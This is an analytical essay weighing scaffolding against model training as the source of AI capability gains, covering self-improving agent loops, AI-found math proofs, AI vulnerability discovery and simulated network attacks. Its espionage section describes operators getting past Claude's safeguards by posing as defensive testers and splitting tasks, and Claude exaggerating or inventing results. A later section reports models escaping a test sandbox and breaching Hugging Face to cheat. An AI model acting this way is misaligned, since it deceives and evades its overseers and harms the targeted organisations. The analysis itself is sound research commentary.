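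Zhang, Zhao and colleagues went beyond coding. In one task the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In another it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The results of both systems can be compared with what people had built:

| System and task | Start | End | Human-built comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
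| *Hyperagents*, paper decisions | 0% | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| *Hyperagents*, robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

The loops ended close to the human designs. The lead on paper decisions is uncertain because the interval runs from 59% to 75%. The starting score of zero only meant that the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. One exception is Polyglot, where the Darwin Gödel Machine far surpassed Aider, a coding scaffold that people had developed for more than a year.

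In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether skill at improving agents transfers to new tasks. They took systems that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and asked them to produce agents for grading olympiad mathematics. The original system made no progress in 50 rounds, but the evolved ones produced much better graders. They had learned general habits, such as keeping records of what they had tried and how well it worked. A runaway loop of self-improvement would need this kind of transfer. But a human engineer would add habits like these early on, and the experiments do not show how many more such gains exist. The researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

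How much a loop can improve a system also depends on what limits that system. *WHALE* (2026) compared searching for a better scaffold with training the weights. On questions that required a search tool, scaffold search alone matched the best accuracy that training reached, with far fewer trial runs, which fits the scaffolding thesis. The mathematics results fit the training thesis, because scaffold search had almost no effect there until a small update to the weights, after which it became effective.

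Running the loop for longer may not help either. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) found that the bottleneck was diagnosing failures correctly. Extra rounds helped only if the model could suggest good changes, and less capable models were harder to improve.

*Continual Harness*, by Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), grew out of a project in which Gemini played Pokémon. People refined Gemini's scaffold by hand during the game, and the system became the first AI to finish *Pokémon Blue*. *Continual Harness* automates this refinement by adding a second model, the "Refiner", which rereads the record of play and updates the prompt, memory, saved skills and subagents without restarting. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Karten reports that 62% of the agent's actions came from saved skills.

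*Prime Agent* (2026) builds this method into a general scaffold. The scaffold scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5 and 25.7% with OpenAI's Terra, according to Huxiu's *YC最新判断：Harness比模型更重要* (2026), a Chinese report on a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator. A scaffold that can save and refine what a model learns still depends on the model to learn something useful.

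### OpenJarvis and the 9-billion-parameter model

Huxiu's summary merges two results about different models. It suggests that OpenJarvis, a system from Stanford, brought a model with 9 billion parameters to within 3.2 points of Claude Opus 4.6 without changing the smaller model's weights. A model that size can run on a good home computer, and the result would be strong evidence for the scaffolding thesis if it were correct.

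Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenJarvis*, replaced Opus 4.6 with the small open model Qwen3.5-9B in two existing scaffolds for personal assistants. They then adjusted the prompts, tools, memory and running software to suit the small model, leaving its weights alone. These are the results for OpenClaw:

| Model and scaffold | PinchBench (assistant tasks) | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 96.0% | 58.0% |
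| Qwen3.5-9B in OpenClaw | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B in OpenJarvis | 88.4% | 41.5% |

The new scaffold recovered 77% of the loss on PinchBench and 57% on GAIA, and the second scaffold recovered nearly the same amounts. Despite this large gain, the small model remained 7.6 points behind on PinchBench and 16.5 points behind on GAIA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues think GAIA requires deeper reasoning than a 9-billion-parameter model can manage with any scaffold.

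The 3.2-point gap is between Qwen3.5-122B, which averaged 80.3% over eight benchmarks, and Opus 4.6, which averaged 83.5%. Qwen3.5-122B is more than 13 times as large as the 9-billion-parameter model. The smaller model reached 100% on PinchBench in a further experiment, but there the search could also retrain it. Depending on the benchmark, 16% to 44% of the changes the search accepted were to the model's weights.

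OpenJarvis also relied on leading models such as Opus 4.6 to read the logs and propose changes to the scaffold, so it does not show a weak model improving itself. The weaker model then used the changed scaffold without further help. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead chose changes at random from the same options, scores were 14 points lower on average. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) likewise found that using a strong model to propose changes is more efficient than using it to do every task.

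This division of labour matters for catastrophic risk because somebody could use a company's best model to write a scaffold and then run it on an open model that the company can't monitor. The open model with the scaffold would still be less capable than the best model, at least on the harder tasks.

### Tasks without a verifier

All these loops need a way to score each change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and each test had a clear result. Testing a change to how an agent chooses research projects might take a month. If it did, 80 rounds run one after another would take almost seven years.

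Predicting which papers a conference accepts depends more on judgement, but *Hyperagents* still scored each agent against the conference's actual decisions. This rewards an agent for agreeing with reviewers, which is different from recognising good research.

Other systems use language models as judges. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a scaffold revise itself by comparing the results of its successive versions. According to two model judges, a few rounds of revision raised the level at which extra computing stopped helping. But a scaffold that had only learned to produce what those judges rate highly would have got the same scores.

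A fixed judge can also become outdated when the agent no longer makes the mistakes the judge looks for. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) therefore rewrites the judging criteria along with the scaffold, and reports gains on unseen tasks. Its experiments ran for a fixed number of rounds on benchmarks, so they don't show what happens when criteria and scaffold drift together for a long time. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) treats knowing which change helped as the hard part, since an apparent gain may come from measurement error or overfitting to the tuning tasks.

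Y Combinator tried this in ordinary office work, where there is no benchmark. According to Huxiu, its agents searched the logs for bugs in their own scaffold and proposed repairs, with mixed results. An agent would see a small problem and suggest a change that affected the whole system. People still review these changes.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A scaffold can also run many copies of a model at once. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the agents proved that a smooth outside force can make a fluid at rest reach infinite speed in a finite time.

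OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the system used an unreleased model that was still in training and was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The system's agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

1. Researchers gave separate groups of agents different versions of each open Millennium problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down.
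2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe.
3. The researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
4. They used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to others.
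5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof, some 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

People therefore did part of the organising and made at least one important decision, to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after the Euler result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents.

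The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of the roughly 300 billion output tokens spent on all the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

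### Two results with much smaller budgets

In October, an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT must take time that grows exponentially, like 2 to the power of some constant times *n*. Claude found a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*.

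According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. If all the Navier–Stokes tokens came from the winning group, its agents averaged about 13 million each, about as many as the entire 3-SAT discovery took.

Another internal Claude model found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Anthropic reports that the model first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. A staff member who is not a mathematician told it to try again. The model then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which checked one another's work. Most of the later human messages were encouragement, such as "keep going".

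| Result | Agents | Output tokens | Cost at GPT-6 Astra's output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 in the winning group | About 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| Zeta function bound | About 60 subagents | 31 million | $1,550 |
| 3-SAT core algorithm | Not published | 14 million | $700 |

The last column is only a common measure for comparing the rows. It leaves out the text the models read, and the real cost of running the internal models is not public.

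A scaffold could easily supply the encouragement. Y Combinator's agents gave up too early, so it built a tool that stops an agent from finishing until it has worked for a minimum time or used a minimum number of tokens. The second zeta attempt succeeded with more agents and more persistence, but it may also have benefited from what the model learned in the first attempt, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

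### Did the model or the organisation do the work?

A team of 10,000 agents can succeed in two ways. If each agent has an independent one-in-3,000 chance of finding a proof, the team will find one about 96% of the time without cooperation. Alternatively, the agents may build on one another's partial results to find a proof that none could have found alone. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, which suggests cooperation, but OpenAI has not reported results for similar agents that could not communicate.

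OpenAI also hasn't reported a run with a weaker model. If the agents didn't cooperate, a model with a one-in-300,000 chance of success per agent would give the same team only about a 3% chance. OpenAI used groups of different sizes, but it doesn't say how the smaller ones did on Navier–Stokes. About 100 agents were enough to get the Euler result, on a related problem, and the larger team started from a solution that this smaller team had found.

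The 3-SAT case is better evidence that the model matters most. An internal OpenAI model proved a similar result at about the same time, and the two companies probably did not find the same decisive scaffold in the same month. It is more likely that both had recently trained much stronger models. Still, "no human input" does not rule out a scaffold. Anthropic has not said how many agents or what tools the model had, and 14 million tokens is far too much for one context window, so some program probably managed the work.

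Separating the two explanations would require running the same large team with an older model, and the new model alone, several times each. The test with an older model would be expensive but possible, since GPT-6 Astra was available when OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof. Without such tests, the proof is weak evidence about what 10,000 copies of an existing public model could do.

These successes also fall outside the scaffolding thesis as defined, because all three used models that outsiders could not run, and the Navier–Stokes result cost millions of dollars. But if a company released a model as strong as the one behind the 3-SAT result, outsiders might need only a simple scaffold and hundreds or thousands of dollars to do similar work.

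## Evidence from finding and exploiting software flaws

Of the fields that could produce a catastrophe, computer security has the most direct evidence on what scaffolds add, because anyone can run a scaffold on public software and see whether it finds real flaws. By contrast, outsiders can't check what 10,000 agents did inside OpenAI.

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that an outsider could abuse, and an *exploit* is a working program or input that abuses it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about. An attacker may have to find a flaw in millions of lines of code, confirm that it is real, build an exploit, and move through the victim's network without getting caught. Much of the argument in 2026 came from treating these steps as a single ability.

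### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. It first gave access to selected companies and open-source developers, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

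The scaffold was simple, and Anthropic had used it with earlier models. It ran Claude Code on a machine cut off from the internet, with the target program, its source code and about a paragraph of instructions. Each copy of the model was assigned a different file to start from, and the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw were assigned first. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

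Because the scaffold was so similar, the differences between Mythos Preview's results and those of Anthropic's older models come mostly from the models themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. In another test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so on ten targets. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this, and the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

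These results are consistent with Opus 4.6 having a small chance of success. A rate of two successes in several hundred attempts may be enough for an attacker who can keep retrying, unless both successes came from the same easy flaw. Zero successes in 7,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of about one in 2,300, compared with one in 700 for Mythos Preview.

### Eight small models and one flaw

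AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, replied within two days. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by the company's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, argued that the competitive advantage in AI security comes from the system around the model and the expertise built into it.

Fort tested eight small or cheap models on the flaw that Anthropic had featured most prominently, a 17-year-old mistake in the operating system FreeBSD that could give an outsider complete control of a machine. He gave the models the faulty function and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

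They did much worse on another of Anthropic's examples, a subtle 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One model explained the flaw fully and another explained it partly. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, described the OpenBSD code as robust.

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part of the search by giving the models the relevant code. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one participant compared this to distinguishing a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find it in a haystack. Fort had also included hints in some of his prompts. He accepts that his results are an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search, but says a good scaffold would narrow the search for them.

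The models also reported flaws that weren't there. A reader found that one of them still flagged the FreeBSD function after FreeBSD had repaired it. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired version. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms matter a great deal in a large codebase. Suppose that 50 of 35,000 files contain a serious flaw and that a scanner catches them all. If it also flags two-thirds of the files without one, somebody will have to pick out the 50 real flaws from more than 23,000 false alarms. The rate would be lower on ordinary code than on freshly repaired functions, which are unusually easy to mistake for flawed ones. But even if the scanner wrongly flagged only one file in a hundred, it would raise seven false alarms for every real flaw.

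Recognising a flaw is also much easier than building an exploit. Fort asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and many of the answers were sensible. None proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to get around a limit on the size of the attack. Several proposed other methods, but Fort did not give the models tools or test whether their ideas worked. He says the experiment does not show that open models can find and exploit the flaw on their own.

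AISLE has a commercial interest in claiming that the system matters more than the model, and Anthropic, which sells models, has an interest in claiming the opposite. Neither company's framing deserves much weight without the experiments behind it.

AISLE's earlier work is better evidence for Fort's view than the test with eight models. Since mid-2025, its system had found more than 180 flaws in over 30 projects, and outsiders had validated them. These included all 12 flaws announced in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE used a range of models available before Mythos Preview, so a good scaffold could already get serious discoveries from existing models. But the scaffold wasn't cheap, since AISLE had spent about a year building and running it, with a good deal of security expertise.

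### A scanner for whole codebases

Fort answered the complaint about isolated code with nano-analyzer, a much simpler system described in *System Over Model*. It is an open-source scanner of about 1,700 lines of Python that does not run the target program or let the model decide where to look. For every file, the scanner calls a model once to write a short security briefing and again to look for flaws, then uses several more rounds to challenge each finding. In those rounds, the model can search the rest of the code for relevant text.

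The scanner received the entire 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw, and then the repaired version. Three models took part in both of Fort's experiments, so their results show roughly what the scaffold changed:

| Model | Found the flaw, given the function | Found the flaw, with the scanner | Cleared the repaired code, given the function | Cleared the repaired code, with the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
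| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

With the scanner, GPT-OSS-20B stopped raising false alarms about this flaw, without any change to its weights, but it missed the flaw once. Three runs are very few, and the experiments were not identical. The search was harder with the scanner, and Fort counted repaired code as cleared if no finding about this flaw remained, even if the scanner reported something else in the file.

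Models did worse with a less specialised scaffold. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, ran open models and leading ones such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in Claude Code, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities in the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. None identified either flaw. With Fort's scanner, whose prompts describe common mistakes of this kind, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Mythos Preview had found it in Claude Code with only general instructions. Specialised prompts therefore seem to have given GPT-5.4 help that the newer Mythos Preview didn't need. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra could play the ARC-AGI-3 games without the elaborate scaffolds that had helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

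Fort then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The run took 10 hours. This run, a scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark tests cost under $100 in total.

Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest, with help from coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a mistake in the same part of the system as the famous flaw, and the project's security team began investigating a memory error that had apparently been in the networking code for 26 years. Fort had triggered that error in a test, but whether an attacker could use it seemed to depend on how the machine was configured.

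This answers the objection about isolated code well, at least for straightforward flaws, because a cheap model found previously unreported mistakes without being told where to look. It only partly answers the objection about false alarms, because a person and, probably, stronger models still had to sort the findings. Fort also doesn't report that the scanner rediscovered the subtle OpenBSD flaw, and when he tested it on flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, it reliably detected only a handful. The scanner doesn't try to build exploits, so the most important objection remains.

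### From a flaw to a working exploit

Anthropic says its main concern all along was Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits, by turning individual flaws into useful pieces of an attack and combining them into a complete one (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Much of AISLE's evidence is therefore about a different ability from the one that led Anthropic to restrict the model.

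Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, was two or three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Twenty-one organisations, chosen from those with access to Mythos Preview, disclosed serious vulnerabilities in far greater numbers than usual that spring. In May the number was 262% above the 2025 level. But they were also spending much more on the search, with Anthropic paying for some of it, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

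The curl project, whose file-transfer software is among the most heavily checked in the world, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. This result comes from only one project, which had few flaws left to find.

Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. This may be a result of its skill with exploits, because a working exploit shows that a flaw is real. An AISLE-style scaffold needs extra rounds of review to get some of the same benefit.

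### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Attackers usually need to do more than break one program. AISI tests this with *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that an agent must take over in a sequence of many steps. For its earlier ranges, AISI ran a series of models in a single ReAct loop with command-line tools, standard attack software and compaction. This scaffold includes the basics that mattered most in the controlled experiments, and it stayed much the same as the models changed.

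AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts inside the network, and each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Range | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
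| Claude Mythos Preview, April test | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22. With a tenth of the token budget, Opus 4.6 had averaged just under 10 steps, so the extra tokens added about as many steps as switching to the newer model did. But Opus 4.6 never reached the end with any token budget AISI tried.

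The newer version of Mythos Preview was a later checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in training. It completed The Last Ones in twice as many runs as the earlier version, though with only ten runs each, the difference could be luck. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before. AISI points out that later versions of the same model can differ noticeably in what they can do. Because one product name can cover several sets of weights, a "frozen" model has to mean a particular set.

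Zero Energy, the hardest range, took five months to build. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier ranges, did not plant a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit how much the models help the public with hacking.

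Neither Astra model needed a large budget. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was just as reliable. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Otherwise, an engineer might have had to build some of those tools into the scaffold.

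A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models started with access to more internal systems than planned, but no login details. AISI compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could break in from outside. The error probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, as long as GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access.

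AISI also accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The ranges show that new training was enough for success with a plain scaffold. AISI did not search for a better scaffold, so the results don't rule out that the older model could have succeeded with one. Still, going from no successes to success in every run is a much larger change than complete scaffolds have usually produced with a fixed model.

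OpenAI's "Critical" danger threshold falls between these two generations. A model meets it if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below the threshold and GPT-6.2 Astra at it, and AISI says its own results support Astra's rating.

None of the ranges had a security team watching for intruders. Zero Energy had automated defences, but it was smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud systems. Taking it over falls far short of disabling services that a whole society depends on.

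### How far behind open models are

People outside the leading companies can't download Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra. Many will build their scaffolds around open models, so it matters how soon those models catch up.

In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested, came out in June and did about as well on short security exercises as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going. A better scaffold would be more likely to help with the second problem.

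Safeguards did little to stop the models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused an exercise, but complied after the request was repeated a few times. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek. But DeepSeek got less far through The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, so most of those attempts would probably stop in the same places.

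If the same lag applied to the later jumps, an open model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview. AISI also didn't try to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag could be somewhat shorter.

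### The espionage campaign of 2025

Some attackers had built their own scaffolds well before Mythos Preview. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, detected two months earlier, whose operators used Claude Code. According to *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored it. Irregular called this the first publicly documented state-backed campaign with a leading model as a core operator.

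Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes a framework that divided each operation into smaller jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude, connected the copies to ordinary security tools, and kept track of progress between sessions. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The attackers got into a few of the targets.

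The framework mostly contributed speed and organisation. Its tools were largely standard open-source software that a human team could have used, and Anthropic did not report that the framework gave Claude a new way to break into systems. It also helped the operators get around Claude's safeguards. They told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and gave it small tasks that each looked harmless without the rest of the plan. Tests of ability can miss this danger, because a scaffold can get a model to do things that it was already able to do but would normally refuse.

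Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. People had to verify its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A better scaffold could have caught some of these errors, since a login is easy to test, but it is harder to write a check for whether a stolen document is valuable.

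Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that others would need to confirm its account or look for the same intruders. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret, since a few human decisions can matter more than thousands of routine actions. Anthropic also had to correct its statement that the system made thousands of requests per second. The system had made thousands in total, often several per second.

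If Anthropic's account is broadly right, by late 2025 an existing model in a custom framework could do most of the work in a real attack. But the attack was of a familiar kind, and the group behind it had the resources of a state.

### What scaffolds cover and what came with new models

Scaffolds help most with finding flaws, because the search can be split into small tasks by file and a cheap model can read all the code. The evidence is strongest for simple, recurring mistakes. Stronger models are still better at finding flaws that depend on several pieces of code interacting in an unlikely way.

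Sorting real flaws from false alarms depends on the check available. For many memory errors, a standard testing tool shows whether the program has misbehaved. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox using this kind of check were real. An older model with a good verifier can therefore be very accurate. Mistakes in a program's logic, such as letting the wrong user see a file, often don't cause a crash, so the same tool would miss them.

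Reliable exploit building appeared with Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is the best available test of whether a choice of scaffold could have made up for an older model. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol on current, widely used systems and reported the success rate of whichever scaffold did best. The rates remained low, and GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found. This is only moderate evidence for the training thesis, because choosing the best of several scaffolds isn't the same as a determined search for a better one.

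GPT-6 Astra was the first model to complete a long attack on a hardened network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all of the company's short exercises on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still had no success against fully hardened targets. This result probably differs from AISI's because Zero Energy gave the models a foothold and Irregular's hardest challenges use real products.

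Many attackers don't need the stages that required new models, because their victims haven't fixed old flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking frameworks, originally built to test defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. This is the kind of cheap scaffolding the scaffolding thesis describes, and it is already doing harm. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

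The scale of attacks could still become dangerous. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit so many neglected flaws. Enough ordinary attacks might disable essential services even if a competent human could have carried out any one of them. That would depend on how many important systems share the same unrepaired flaws and how quickly their owners can restore those systems.

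The models have improved least at evading detection. In Irregular's exercises on this skill, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Retrying helps little here, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

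## What the answer changes for safety, testing and regulation

A scaffold can change how safely a model behaves as well as how much it can do. In 2023 Christiano argued that, at any given level of capability, people are safer relying on a scaffold around a modest model than on a larger model.

### Christiano's argument and the reply

An agent like AutoGPT works in steps that a person can read, and at each step the model takes an action that a person would probably approve of. It doesn't need a measurable goal to maximise, so it has less opportunity for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure without doing what people wanted. Scaffolding also lets people reach a given level of capability with weaker models. Christiano thought weaker models were less likely to develop *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. People can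 also inspect a system and intervene in more places when it is built from parts they understand.

One commenter on Christiano's post expected companies to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning instead. The commenter thought the results would be hard to audit or align, and that models' written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to what they were doing. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to performance, and he was willing to bet that models would gain more and more from written reasoning and tools, compared with answering immediately.

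The commenter was right that companies would rely heavily on reinforcement learning. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Christiano was also partly right. Models still gain a lot from tools and written reasoning, although they can now do more without writing anything down.

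Christiano had also thought that agents might become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models took information that helped them cheat on the test, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS. This was serious reward hacking, whether or not the agents were as useful as people by then.

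Christiano's original claim is consistent with all of this, because he was comparing two ways to reach the same capability, while the commenter was predicting which one companies would choose. But anyone who builds a scaffold today will probably put it around a model that a company has already trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which removes much of the safety advantage. Readable steps also give little protection against misuse, because an attacker who reads them wants the attack to succeed.

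### Does wrapping a model change how it behaves?

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from four tests, which covered social bias, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

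One scaffold was a ReAct loop. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, which the first copy could then revise. The "map-reduce" scaffold split each question into parts, sent each part to a separate call and combined the results. The table gives the share of answers that Gringras scored as safe or correct:

| Set-up | All four tests | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
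| Model alone | 75.9% | 83.5% | 33.8% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 84.4% | 34.1% |
| Critic | 75.0% | 87.6% | 36.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 64.2% | 34.2% |

ReAct and the critic lowered the overall rate by less than a point, which is within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as no practical difference. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because most of the questions were multiple-choice and the separate calls usually didn't see the answer options. Gringras repeated 200 of the questions on five models with the options restored. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

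Question format also affected scores without map-reduce. When Gringras asked the same safety questions in open-ended form, scores were about 5 to 20 points higher than in multiple-choice form. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

The averages don't show how much the effect varies between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% but raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company therefore can't assume that a scaffold harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

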